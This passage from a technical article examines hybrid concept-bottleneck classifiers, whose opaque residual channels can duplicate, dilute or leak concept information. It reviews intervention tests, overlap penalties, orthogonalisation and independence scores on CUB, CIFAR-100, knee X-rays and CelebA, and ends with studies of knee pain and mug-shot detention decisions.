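| CUB, concepts per photograph | Concepts only | 47% | 37% | 2% | – |
| | With residual | 76% | 77% | 74% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Concepts only | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| | With residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
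| Knee X-rays | Concepts only | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
| | With residual | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |

In the first pair of rows, the true concepts identify 99% of the birds, so a residual could add at most one point. Adding a residual to the predicted concepts raises accuracy by four points, presumably by compensating for some concepts that the network misread. But the classifier relies on the residual far more than this gain suggests. Replacing a bird's concepts with another bird's lowers accuracy only from 79% to 75%, while replacing the residual with a random one lowers it to 4%.

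Either input was enough to learn the species, and nothing in the training objective favoured the concepts. The residual may even have had an advantage, because the network could adapt it to the training photographs. This can make the label predictor rely on it too much, which would also explain why the hybrid reaches only 93% with the true concepts, six points below the model without a residual.

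These interventions make the two inputs conflict, and a classifier that gave the residual only slightly more weight might still follow it nearly every time. The concepts can therefore influence predictions despite the low figure for random residuals. Correcting the concepts raises accuracy from 79% to 93%, probably because they settle cases in which the residual is inconclusive.

#### The same photographs with different annotations

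CUB's concepts are complete because researchers usually assign them by species. If more than half of a species' photographs show a black wing, researchers record a black wing for all of them. This majority vote removes annotators' mistakes, but it also makes the concepts a function of the label. The concepts then perfectly distinguish species with different profiles, so I(Y; Z | C) is close to zero whatever the photographs contain.

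Zabounidis and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original annotations for each photograph. The gain from the residual rose from 4 points to 29. The photographs and species were the same, so most of this difference must come from the quality of the records. The concept-only classifier did worse with the annotators' answers (37%) than with the network's predictions of them (47%), probably because the predictions average out mistakes by individual annotators. Random concepts barely affected the hybrid here, and Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that it had learned to ignore the concepts.

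A reported gain on CUB is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which annotations the researchers used. Researchers can use the usual annotations to measure how well a side channel corrects errors in predicted concepts, but these annotations are unsuitable for testing whether a photograph contains information they lack.

#### Concepts that are incomplete by design

On CIFAR-100, the concepts are 20 broad categories, each covering five of the 100 classes. Identifying one of 100 equally common classes takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The category provides log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, and the residual must provide the remaining log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If the photographs determine the class, the completeness score is 4.32/6.64 = 0.65.

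The concept-only model's accuracy of 11% suggests that it identified the category slightly more than half of the time and then chose at random among five classes. Identifying the category every time would have given only 20%, so at least 40 of the 49 points that the residual added must come from information about the class within a category. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that opaque features can add information the concepts lack.

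The residual also contained the category. Replacing the category with a random one lowered accuracy only from 60% to 59%, so the classifier must have taken both the category and the class within it from the residual. These interventions cannot show on their own whether the residual adds information. Random concepts and random residuals produced almost the same pattern of results here as on CUB, even though the true concepts are complete on CUB and leave out a third of the label information here.

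The knee X-rays are an intermediate case. Random findings lower the hybrid's accuracy by only five points, far less than the random residuals mentioned earlier. The residual also makes correcting the findings less effective, which matters more in practice. The radiologists' findings raise accuracy to 96% without a residual, but only to 78% with one. Before correction, the residual improves accuracy by three points.

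#### Why corrections alone can mislead

Researchers often test a hybrid only by supplying true concepts. Havasi and colleagues tested their side channel this way because Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would make corrections ineffective. On the hospital records, corrections worked just as well for models trained with some concepts withheld as for the model trained on all of them. On CUB, models trained with only one or two groups of concepts responded less well to corrections, but those trained with more groups soon caught up.

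Those results are encouraging, but Zabounidis and colleagues show that they are not enough to establish that the classifier relies little on the side channel. The plain residual on CUB also improved substantially with true concepts, and only the test with random concepts revealed that the classifier could identify 75% of birds when given the wrong concepts. Havasi and colleagues' classifier may still rely less on its side channel, because the channel's variables take only two values and it was trained differently. Running the random-concept test on their classifier would show whether it does.

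Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested their hybrid by deleting a concept from the classifier. A class always appeared with an unrelated object in the training photographs, such as a table with a dog, but not in the test photographs. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Over ten such cases, average accuracy on the affected class rose from 65.6% to 75.0% for the concept-only model and from 65.7% to 71.3% for the hybrid. They suggest that the residual still contained information about the deleted concept.

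The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. The concept-only model gained more in six cases, the hybrid gained more in three, and they tied in one. The average difference is 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 assuming the cases are independent. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete in nine similar cases, the two models gained almost equally, 9.9 and 9.4 points.

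### Discouraging overlap

If the residual repeats the concepts, one remedy is to discourage the repetition during training. Zabounidis and colleagues compared three ways to do this, two of which remove only linear relationships. One of these two penalises the squared covariance between each concept and each residual unit. The other, whitening, transforms the concepts and residual units together so that none of them correlate.

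The third penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the two layers. An additional network, q, learns to predict the residual from the concepts, and the penalty is

average log q(r | own concepts) − average log q(r | another image's concepts)

If the concepts reveal nothing about the residual, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero. On CUB with concepts per species, the methods gave these results:

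| Residual | Unchanged | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

Whitening and the mutual information penalty perform equally well when the classifier is given the true concepts, but with random concepts, accuracy is 60% for one method and 19% for the other. On CIFAR-100, the mutual information penalty left accuracy at 60% when the predicted category was unchanged, and raised it from 72% to 83% when the true category was supplied. The residual therefore complemented the category better, helping the classifier choose correctly among the category's five classes more often.

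Where the concepts were complete, accuracy with true concepts fell steadily as the plain residual grew. On CIFAR-100, this accuracy peaked when the plain residual had about two units and then declined, but with the mutual information penalty it kept improving as units were added. A larger residual can hold more of the missing information, but it can also duplicate more of what the concepts already provide.

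Zabounidis and colleagues tested whether the measured overlap predicts accuracy with true concepts. On CIFAR-100, estimated mutual information explained between 79% and 88% of the variation in that accuracy for residuals of 8 to 32 units, while linear correlation explained at most 13%. On CUB, however, linear correlation was the better predictor for residuals of up to 8 units and again at 32. Estimating mutual information is useful for comparing training methods, but a developer checking whether a particular classifier relies on its residual should run the interventions.

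The penalty lowered accuracy, measured without interventions, by three points on both versions of CUB and from 72% to 67% on the knee X-rays, where the concept-only model had reached 69%. In the later journal version, *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) add CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and a set of animal photographs. They report that standard residuals overlap substantially with the concepts, and that reducing the mutual information restores reliance on the concepts and the effect of corrections "without sacrificing predictive performance". In the 2023 results, the penalty preserved accuracy only on CIFAR-100.

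Debot and Marra object that removing overlap is neither sufficient nor necessary, because a classifier can still rely mainly on a residual that contains only new information, and it can ignore one that duplicates the concepts. Removing overlap can also harm the rule-selecting models described earlier, in which the side channel chooses which rule to apply. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the label and the side channel must be independent of them, that choice becomes random.

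Marcou and colleagues, by contrast, accept overlap and update the residual after a correction, as described earlier. Their model treats the concept scores and residual scores as jointly normal. With one concept and one residual unit, a correction changes the residual by

(covariance / variance of the concept score) × (corrected score − predicted score)

If the variance is 1, the covariance is 0.5, and the correction raises the concept score from −1 to 2, then the residual score rises by 1.5. Marcou and colleagues aim for a residual that partly depends on the concept, because an independent residual wouldn't change with the correction and a copy of the concept would add no information.

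To test this, they cut CUB's list from 112 concepts to 22 and a list of 85 animal traits to 9, and added 20 residual units. They report that their model was more accurate than competing models on these incomplete lists and that corrections still worked. People had already named the concepts omitted in these tests, and those concepts belong to whole classes. Gaps in a real list may be harder to describe and less closely tied to the label.

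### Comparing predictions without the side channel

The three interventions produce several numbers, and what counts as a good result depends on whether the concepts are complete. Debot and Marra propose a single measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score. They run the classifier normally and then in a "bottleneck mode", in which the side channel has the same distribution for every image:

score = share of images for which the two predictions agree

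A score of 100% means that the side channel never changes the prediction. Unlike the completeness score, this score detects when a classifier takes the label from a redundant side-channel unit, because holding that unit fixed changes the predictions.

The score is easy to compute, but a moderate value can be misleading. On a yes-or-no task with evenly split answers, two unrelated sets of predictions agree half of the time, so a score of 60% is close to what a classifier would get if its two modes made unrelated predictions. If both modes answered "yes" for 80% of the images, unrelated predictions would agree 68% of the time.

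Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to describe the uncertainty from a limited number of test images:

P(|estimate − true score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²)

The reported 95% interval of 58% to 62%, for an estimate of 60% on 1,000 images, is too narrow. Setting the right side of the bound to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2000) = 0.043, so the interval should be about 56% to 64%. Narrowing it to the reported width would require about 4,600 images.

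#### Adding two digits

One of Debot and Marra's two datasets, MNIST-Addition, pairs images of handwritten digits and labels each pair with its sum. The concepts are the identities of the two digits, so they determine the label completely. Some of their models predict the label with a neural network, which can easily learn to add. Even these models had low independence scores when trained only for accuracy, which means they relied on the side channel although they didn't need it.

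Debot and Marra then added a term to the training objective that penalizes differences between the two modes. The models with a neural label predictor kept their high accuracy and stopped depending on the side channel, which confirms that it was not essential to their accuracy.

Linear label predictors could be accurate or independent, but not both, for a reason similar to that for XOR. Each possible sum has its own yes-or-no output, and the output for "5" must be yes for the pairs (0, 5) and (5, 0) and no for (0, 0) and (5, 5). A linear score is one number for the first digit plus one for the second, so the scores of the two correct pairs add up to the same total as those of the two wrong pairs, and no threshold can separate them.

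The difficulty comes partly from the choice of output. If the classifier instead picked the highest of 19 scores, one for each sum s, a linear rule would be enough. For digits a and b, the score

2s(a + b) − s²

is highest when s = a + b. With that output layer, the side channel would lose its apparent value without any change to the concepts or the images. A rule-based model improved in a comparable way when Debot and Marra supplied it with rules from a decision tree, after which it was almost perfectly accurate and independent of its side channel.

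#### Recognising young faces

Debot and Marra trained models on CelebA to predict whether annotators had called a face male, young or attractive, using other attributes such as "gray hair" as concepts. These concepts don't determine the labels, so the side channel can add information, and reducing reliance on it eventually lowers accuracy. Models trained only for accuracy again had low independence scores. With the penalty, the researchers could choose how much accuracy to give up for a higher score.

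Part of the improvement in the score may come from how the side channel was switched off. For most models trained without the penalty, it was replaced with its average over the training images, a value the label predictor may never have received as input. For models trained with the penalty, it was replaced with a fixed value learned for this purpose. An unfamiliar input can change predictions even if the classifier depends only slightly on the side channel, so the two scores are not fully comparable.

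They also tried two existing methods that encourage a classifier to use its concepts. One, based on *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (CREAM, 2025), sets the whole side channel to zero for randomly chosen batches of training data, so the label predictor sometimes has to work without it. This raised the independence score, but only as long as accuracy didn't suffer. The other, based on *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), trains the concept part to predict the label on its own and adds the side channel's output to the result, much as a post-hoc hybrid does. This improved the score only slightly, because the side channel can still override the concepts even when they are useful by themselves.

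The clearest comparison is between two linear classifiers for "young". The most accurate one trained without the penalty classified 84.94% of faces correctly, and many of its largest weights belonged to uninterpretable side-channel units. The most accurate one trained with the penalty classified 84.75% correctly. Its largest weights belonged to concepts such as gray hair, and the total weight had shifted strongly from the side channel to the concepts.

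Weights are an imperfect measure of reliance because a side-channel unit has no fixed scale. If the network doubles a unit's values and the classifier halves its weight, every prediction stays the same but the unit appears half as important. The independence score doesn't have this problem. The difference of 0.19 percentage points shows that little of the first classifier's accuracy depended on its large opaque weights, but a developer who saw only those weights could easily have concluded that the concepts were missing something important about age.

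## How opaque features change the explanation

The first classifier of young faces gave the opaque features large weights, but its accuracy hardly depended on them. Duplication alone can produce this pattern. When Z repeats a concept, a classifier can split the concept's effect between the two inputs. This split, called dilution, makes the concept look less important than it is.

### How a duplicate dilutes a concept

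Suppose the label is a severity score, y = 2c + noise, where c is a concept score with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One opaque unit, z, is an exact copy of c. A linear model predicts

ŷ = w·c + v·z

Since z = c, only the sum w + v affects the prediction. Weights of 2 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 1 and 1, or 5 and −3.

Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ(w² + v²). For any given sum, this penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal. With 1,000 cases and λ = 10, the solutions are

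concept alone: w = 2 × 1000 / (1000 + 10) = 1.98

concept and copy: w = v = 2 × 1000 / (2 × 1000 + 10) = 0.995

The two weights add up to 1.99, so the predictions barely change, but the concept appears half as important. With nine copies in Z, the concept's weight would drop to 0.20. A single copy would also reduce it to 0.20 if the copy's values were three times as large as the concept's, because a larger input needs only a small weight, which the penalty favours. A network can produce activations on that scale.

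Dilution also occurs without a ridge penalty. In *deepregression*, Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2021) describe software that combines regression with deep networks. They simulated 1,000 cases with y = 2x + noise and gave x to both a linear term and a small neural network. The linear term's weight was 0.91, compared with 2.01 in an ordinary regression without the network.

Different importance scores shrink by different amounts. In the ridge example, the concept's weight halves. Another common score, the extra squared error after shuffling the concept across cases, is 2w², so it falls to a quarter, from about 8 to about 2. The extra error after retraining without the concept is almost zero because the copy replaces it. All three scores correctly describe a classifier that has both inputs, but they don't measure how strongly the concept is related to severity.

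Corrections also change the prediction less. Suppose a bone spur raises the log-odds of severe arthritis from −1 to 1, and so the probability from 27% to 73%. The network misses a spur in both the concept and the side channel. If the spur's weight is split evenly between the two, a radiologist who corrects the concept raises the log-odds only to 0, a probability of 50%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this kind of intervention, which updates the path through the concepts and leaves the side channel at its predicted value. Such a split may be why corrections helped the knee hybrid of Zabounidis and colleagues so much less than the model without a residual.

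### Fitting the concepts first

One remedy is the two-stage method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which freezes the concept predictor before fitting Z to the remaining error. In the duplicate example, the concept gets its full weight of 2, and adding the copy does not reduce the error further.

The cost appears when z is a different sign of disease that tends to accompany the concept. Let y = c + z, where c is a bone-spur score and z measures joint-space narrowing, which the list of concepts omits. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Fitted alone, c gets a weight of 1.5, because it also stands in for part of the narrowing. The remaining error is z − 0.5c, and the best correction based on z alone is 0.75z. The two-stage model is therefore

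ŷ = 1.5c + 0.75z

Its mean squared error is 0.19, whereas fitting both inputs together would give zero.

The second stage can remove this error if its embedding also contains c. It then learns z − 0.5c, which brings the total weight on c back to 1, but anyone who reads only the frozen predictor will still see 1.5. Freezing the first stage therefore keeps the reported weight constant, while the second stage can still change the concept's effect in the whole model.

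### Orthogonalisation

Semi-structured regression adds a deep network to a statistical model whose coefficients people can read. If C is a table with one row per case and one column per concept, and Z is the matching table of activations, the model's output is

η = Cw + Zγ

For a yes-or-no label, η is the log-odds. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, point out that the network can express linear effects too, so the same predictions are compatible with many values of w. Their solution is to remove from Z everything that a linear function of the concepts can predict:

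Z̃ = (I − P)Z, where P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

η = Cw + Z̃γ

P replaces each column of activations with its best linear prediction from the concepts. The identity matrix I leaves each column unchanged, so applying I − P gives the prediction errors, which make up Z̃. A column that exactly copies a concept becomes zero. In the *deepregression* simulation, this step restored the weight from 0.91 to 2.00. The network can still learn interactions between concepts, because no linear function of the concepts fully predicts them.

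The standard design orthogonalises a network only if the network shares inputs with the regression. One demonstration by Rügamer and colleagues predicts the prices of 3,504 Airbnb apartments in Munich from photographs, written descriptions and features such as the number of beds. The photographs and descriptions are separate inputs, so by this rule the model adds their activations without orthogonalising them, even though a photograph can show how many beds there are. The software lets users request orthogonalisation, and the developer of a hybrid image classifier would need to do so.

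#### The cost during training

Networks usually train on small batches of cases, so the software computes P separately for each batch. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) shows that the deep part vanishes if a batch has fewer cases than the regression has features. With 112 concept scores and batches of 64 photographs, a linear function of the concepts could reproduce any column of activations, leaving nothing in Z̃. In larger batches, each prediction still depends on which other cases are in the batch. Turning off orthogonalisation after training removes that dependence but does not fix a network that trained badly.

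The loss of accuracy varied widely across Rügamer's six benchmark datasets. On the Airfoil dataset, the mean squared error was 14 without orthogonalisation, 113 with orthogonalisation during training, and 119 with no deep network at all, so the constrained network contributed almost nothing. On two other datasets, the constraint made almost no difference. Rügamer also proves that when there are more cases than features, the constrained model can represent the same functions as the unconstrained one, so the loss of accuracy must come from the training process.

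#### Adjusting the weights afterwards

Rügamer's alternative is to train the model without constraints and then move the shared linear part from the network to the concepts:

w̃ = w + (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀZγ

The model then uses Z̃ in place of Z. Every prediction stays the same, because the amount added to Cw equals the amount removed from Zγ. In a model of US flight delays, this adjustment barely changed most estimated effects but enlarged those of the scheduled departure and arrival times. Dilution can therefore affect some features much more than others.

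Assigning shared variation to the concepts is a convention. In the example with spurs and narrowing, the adjustment rewrites c + z as 1.5c + (z − 0.5c). Both versions give identical predictions, so they fit the data equally well. The weight of 1.5 is the average difference in severity between knees whose spur scores differ by one, and the weight of 1 is that difference when their narrowing is the same. Assigning the shared part to Z instead would leave a concept with no weight if Z contained an exact copy of it. The adjusted weight is therefore not evidence that spurs, rather than narrowing, account for the shared part.

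The effect of a correction depends on the same choice. If a radiologist raises the spur score by 1 and z stays fixed, the prediction rises by 1 in both versions. It rises by 1.5 only if the software holds z − 0.5c fixed, and so also raises z by 0.5. In this linear case, this matches Marcou and colleagues' rule for updating a residual after a correction. The larger change makes sense if whatever hid the spur also hid some narrowing, but it makes the prediction too high if the network measured the narrowing correctly.

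#### Penalties on shared information

A penalty on the mutual information between the concepts and the residual builds a similar convention into the network. A residual independent of the spur score cannot contain all of the narrowing, so the concept has to account for the shared part. Unlike linear orthogonalisation, this penalty can also discourage non-linear copies. However, it relies on an additional network to estimate the shared information, and can miss copies that network doesn't detect. It also lowered accuracy in most of the experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues.

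### The case against leakage

All these remedies take the concept scores at face value. If the scores themselves contain other information, a large weight on "bone spur" may partly reflect something else in the image. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee X-rays by giving each model only one of the ten findings. They compared the models' errors with those of a predictor that received the radiologists' own value for that finding. The figures are typical errors in the predicted grade:

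| Model | One finding (range over the ten) | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and grade trained jointly | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Concepts first, then grade from predicted concepts | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Grade predictor trained on true concepts | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concepts supplied | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single finding worked almost as well as all ten. The lowest error, 0.44, came from one of the two least informative findings, whose true value gave an error of 0.80. The score for that finding must have contained much other information about the grade, so an explanation that attributed the prediction to that finding would be false.

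Margeloiu and colleagues regard the other two training methods as similar to the predictor with true concepts. But the model trained in stages had a lower error than that predictor for nine findings and the same error for the tenth. This suggests some leakage even though its concept network never received the grade. Mahinpei and colleagues also found such leakage in their experiments.

On the bird photographs, Margeloiu and colleagues compared how important each concept was to the predicted species, using integrated gradients, a method that adds up how the output responds as an input moves from a baseline to its actual value. Importance scores from the predictor with true concepts explained 47% of the variation in the staged model's scores and 24% in the joint model's. These low figures are weaker evidence than the one-finding test. Many bird concepts are redundant, so two predictors trained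 on the same true concepts might also disagree, and Margeloiu and colleagues do not report how closely two such predictors match.

Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each concept. "Wing pattern" responded to the entire bird, and "leg colour" did not respond to the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different mapping method and found that the bird's eye seemed relevant to many concepts. Information about the label does not fully explain the poor maps, because they were just as poor when the concept network never received the species. A better explanation may be that most of these concepts describe a species rather than an individual photograph, so a network can infer leg colour from the head. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping methods may be unsuitable.

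#### Removing leakage from the scores

Almudévar and colleagues trace these failures to the training objective, which does not penalise extra information in a concept score. They therefore add a penalty that pulls the score for a yes-or-no concept towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. They also add random noise to the score, which makes it harder to encode other information in small deviations from those values.

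To measure leakage, they left some known factors off the concept list. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about an omitted factor the scores resolved beyond what the true concepts already did. The two columns on the right give accuracy on the main task:

| Dataset | Uncertainty resolved, no penalty | With strongest penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | With strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
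| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Shapes3D and MPI3D are image collections whose makers varied factors such as colour and position separately. On both, the penalty removed the measured leakage and most of the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it removed hardly any leakage and still lowered accuracy by about three points. Almudévar and colleagues say the lower accuracy "should not be viewed negatively", because it indicates that predictions depend less on information outside the concepts. That is reasonable if decisions are supposed to be based only on the concepts, but the lost accuracy still matters to a user who needs accurate predictions.

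Their measure can also miss leakage. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the scores removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted factors, wall and floor colour, yet the model identified every shape. Since the strongest penalty reduced accuracy to 30%, the scores under the weakest penalty must have contained information about the shape in some other way.

The evidence from corrections is more favourable. Without the penalty, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. When users corrected only some of the concepts, models with a weak or moderate penalty generally responded best, although the methods barely differed on the animal photographs. For future work, Almudévar and colleagues suggest putting task information that the concepts lack in a separate component. They therefore object to unlabelled information inside a concept score but not to all uses of opaque features.

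### The case for controlled leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that, with an incomplete list of concepts, some leakage is necessary for useful accuracy. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must have a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves alone. With R as all the residual parts together, the conditions are

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

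localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the representations of all the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ for their true values. Sufficiency means that the residual holds all the information about the label that the image adds to the concepts. Localisation means that the correctable part carries as much information about the label, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept does given the other concepts. Localisation fails if R contains a copy of a concept, because the correctable part then adds nothing to R and the left side is zero even when the concept is informative.

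However, localisation can also fail when the two parts are perfectly separate. In the XOR example, one concept might be listed while the residual contains only the other. The listed concept alone gives no information about the label, so the right side is zero. Given the residual, the listed concept determines the label, so the left side is one bit. The formula therefore does not quite match the idea behind it when concepts interact with missing information.

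#### The full-intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss to the usual training objective. It measures the error after replacing every predicted concept with its true value:

L_int = average of −log p(y | true concepts C, residual R)

With an ideal label predictor, the lowest possible value is the remaining uncertainty

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

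Training cannot change H(Y | C), so lowering this loss increases I(Y; R | C), which is sufficiency. The proof assumes that the correction changes only the concept part, not R.

This formula does not penalise a residual that also copies the concepts, because adding a copy of C to R leaves H(Y | C, R) unchanged. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore only hypothesises that localisation will follow. His reason is that neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions, and encoding a concept again is unnecessary if the predictor can already read it from its own input. As support, he trained an otherwise opaque network with this loss, overwriting 22 of its units with true concept values but never training those units to predict concepts. They still came to match their concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81.

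Good performance with true concepts doesn't guarantee localisation. The label predictor in Zabounidis and colleagues' bird classifier also learned from true concepts and responded to corrections, yet random concepts barely lowered its accuracy.

#### Twenty-two concepts and 500 opaque units

In his main test on CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of the 112 concepts and added 500 opaque units. With the full-intervention loss, the hybrid identified 73.3% of birds, compared with 47.6% for a concept-only model whose label predictor had learned from true concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The hybrid responded to corrections only when trained with this loss.

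He then compared the two models' explanations. Both label predictors are linear, so he listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and counted how many the lists shared. The hybrid and the concept-only model shared 4.31 of five on average. Two concept-only models with different random seeds shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the concept-only model. Five inputs chosen at random from the hybrid's 522 would share about 0.05 with the concept-only model's list. The result also held for lists of other lengths. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid uses the concepts much as the concept-only model does, so he sees no reason to call only one of them interpretable.

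This is stronger evidence than the importance scores of Margeloiu and colleagues because it includes a comparison between seeds. The comparison shows that the loss keeps the opaque units from displacing the concepts at the top of the list.

### What the weight overlap misses

The list of top weights doesn't show the combined effect of many small ones. Suppose a species has five concept weights of 1 and 500 opaque weights of 0.1, and all the concepts and opaque units are independent. If each concept is present in half of the photographs, the concepts contribute a variance of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 to the species' score. If each opaque unit has a variance of 1, the opaque units contribute 500 × 0.01 = 5, which is 80% of the total, even though the five largest weights all belong to concepts.

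Overlap also doesn't detect a uniform drop in the concept weights. If the residual partly copies every concept, all the weights may halve without changing their order. The top five would be the same, but each correction would have half its former effect. Espinosa Zarlenga's correction tests partly address this by showing that accuracy improves as users supply more concepts. Measuring how often the hybrid would follow the residual when it disagreed with the concepts would require the random-concept test.

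The hybrid classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly and the concept-only model 47.6%, so the two must have given different answers on at least 25.7%. Their lists of important concepts are nearly identical, so the lists can't explain those differences. Most of the differences presumably come from the opaque units, which the developer added to improve accuracy.

### When a partial explanation is enough

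Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a concept-only model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. This reply conflates explaining the species with explaining the prediction. If a concept-only model uses yes-or-no concepts, its concepts and weights reproduce every prediction exactly, including the wrong ones. They only partly explain why the bird belongs to its species. In a hybrid, the listed concepts also explain the species only partly, and they don't determine the prediction. In both models, the step from the photograph to the concepts remains opaque.

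A partial explanation may be enough for a birdwatcher, who can see the wing colour, correct the app and get a better answer even if the app also uses unnamed features. A radiologist needs more, because a correction that should raise the probability of severe arthritis to 73% might raise it only to 50%. A partial explanation is not enough for an auditor who has to rule out a forbidden influence, because that influence could be in the unexplained part.

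With a linear label predictor, a developer can at least report how large the opaque part is for each case. Suppose the concepts favour one species over another by 1.5 points and the opaque units favour the other by 2. The hybrid predicts the second species, but a list of its most important concepts would explain the first. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score measures how often switching off the side channel changes the answer, but a user looking at one photograph needs to know whether it changes the answer for that photograph. The size of each part also depends on how the variation shared by Z and the concepts is assigned, so the developer has to state whether the concept part includes it.

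## Studies of medical images and court decisions

Hospitals and courts usually have variables that professionals already use, such as a radiologist's grade or a defendant's age, rather than a list of concepts drawn up for a classifier. The practical question is whether an opaque score adds information to those variables, and the answer depends largely on which variables the researchers put in C.

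### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

The Osteoarthritis Initiative, the source of the knee X-rays in several earlier experiments, also recorded how much pain participants reported. Black patients, and patients with less money or education, report more pain than others whose knees have the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade. Stanford HAI, an artificial intelligence institute at Stanford University, describes two explanations. Factors outside the knee, such as stress, may worsen the pain, or the grade may not reflect all the damage that causes pain.

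Researchers at Stanford and three other universities tried to decide between them by training a network to predict patients' reported pain from X-rays alone. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained it on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of 1,295 others. During training, the network also learned to predict 19 findings visible on X-rays. Both groups came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, so the test used new patients from the same study.

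Comparing patients with the same radiologists' grade for arthritis severity reduced the racial gap in average pain by 9% (95% interval 3% to 16%), and comparing patients with the same network score reduced it by 43%. The results were similar for gaps by income and education.

This comparison replaces the grade with the score instead of adding the score to the grade. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean that the score predicts pain better or measures damage. If the network could infer race from the X-ray and raised its prediction for Black patients, the score could shrink the gap by partly standing in for race. Testing the score among Black patients with the same grade would rule this out, because race could not explain differences in their pain.

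The researchers also compared networks trained without any Black patients with networks trained on equally large sets that included them. The networks trained on the diverse sets predicted pain better and reduced the racial gap more. This result fits both explanations. Some painful damage may be more common in Black patients, so a network must be trained on images of their knees to learn to recognize it. Alternatively, the diverse sets may have let the networks learn to associate race with pain, which they can't do without Black patients in the training data.

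Even if the signal comes from the knee, the score may only measure familiar damage more finely than the grade does, or reflect one of the 19 findings that the grade leaves out. The grade has only five values, while the score is continuous. *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning* also notes that radiologists differ in how they assign Kellgren-Lawrence grades and that neighbouring grades overlap. Distinguishing these possibilities from an unknown defect requires a model containing all 19 findings, because a comparison with the grade alone cannot separate them.

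### Mug shots and detention decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, accept that the knee study found physical defects that medicine does not yet understand, but point out that it could not isolate them. They try to name an opaque signal in American judges' decisions about whether a defendant awaits trial in jail or at home. Judges usually make this decision within two days of an arrest, and by law they should base it on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again.

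The data cover arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from January 2017 to January 2020. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network on 22,696 mug shots to predict the judge's decision, and used 9,604 other cases for their main results. No person appeared in both sets. They did not open a further 19,009 cases until the journal had accepted the article. About a quarter of these came from the last six months, when judges detained 15% of defendants, down from 23% earlier. The main findings also held in these cases, but all the data came from the same county.

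A second model, made of boosted decision trees, used the charge, prior record, age and gender. A weighted average of the two models had an AUC of 0.780, and the mug shot alone had 0.625. Since 0.5 is the AUC of random guessing, Ludwig and Mullainathan calculate that the face accounts for

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 45%

of the predictive signal. The same calculation with R², the share of variation that a model explains, gives 27%. Neither figure is a gain over the court records. If the records already contained everything the photograph reveals, both shares would be unchanged and the photograph would add nothing.

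None of several more elaborate methods of combining the photograph with the records improved on the weighted average. Either the charge has little effect on how the photograph relates to the decision, or the networks had too few cases to learn that effect.

#### What the score adds to known traits

The direct test of added signal is a set of regressions on the 9,604 cases. The known factors are gender, age, race, skin tone, and how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy the person looks to independent raters:

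| Variables in the regression | AUC | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| Known factors | 0.586 | 0.016 |
| Network's score | 0.625 | 0.033 |
| Known factors and score | 0.633 | 0.037 |
| Known factors, score and people's guesses | 0.635 | 0.038 |

Paid volunteers saw two mug shots matched on gender, race and age, and guessed which defendant the judge had detained. Their guesses could draw on traits that people recognise but cannot put into words. The volunteers were right 51.4% of the time.

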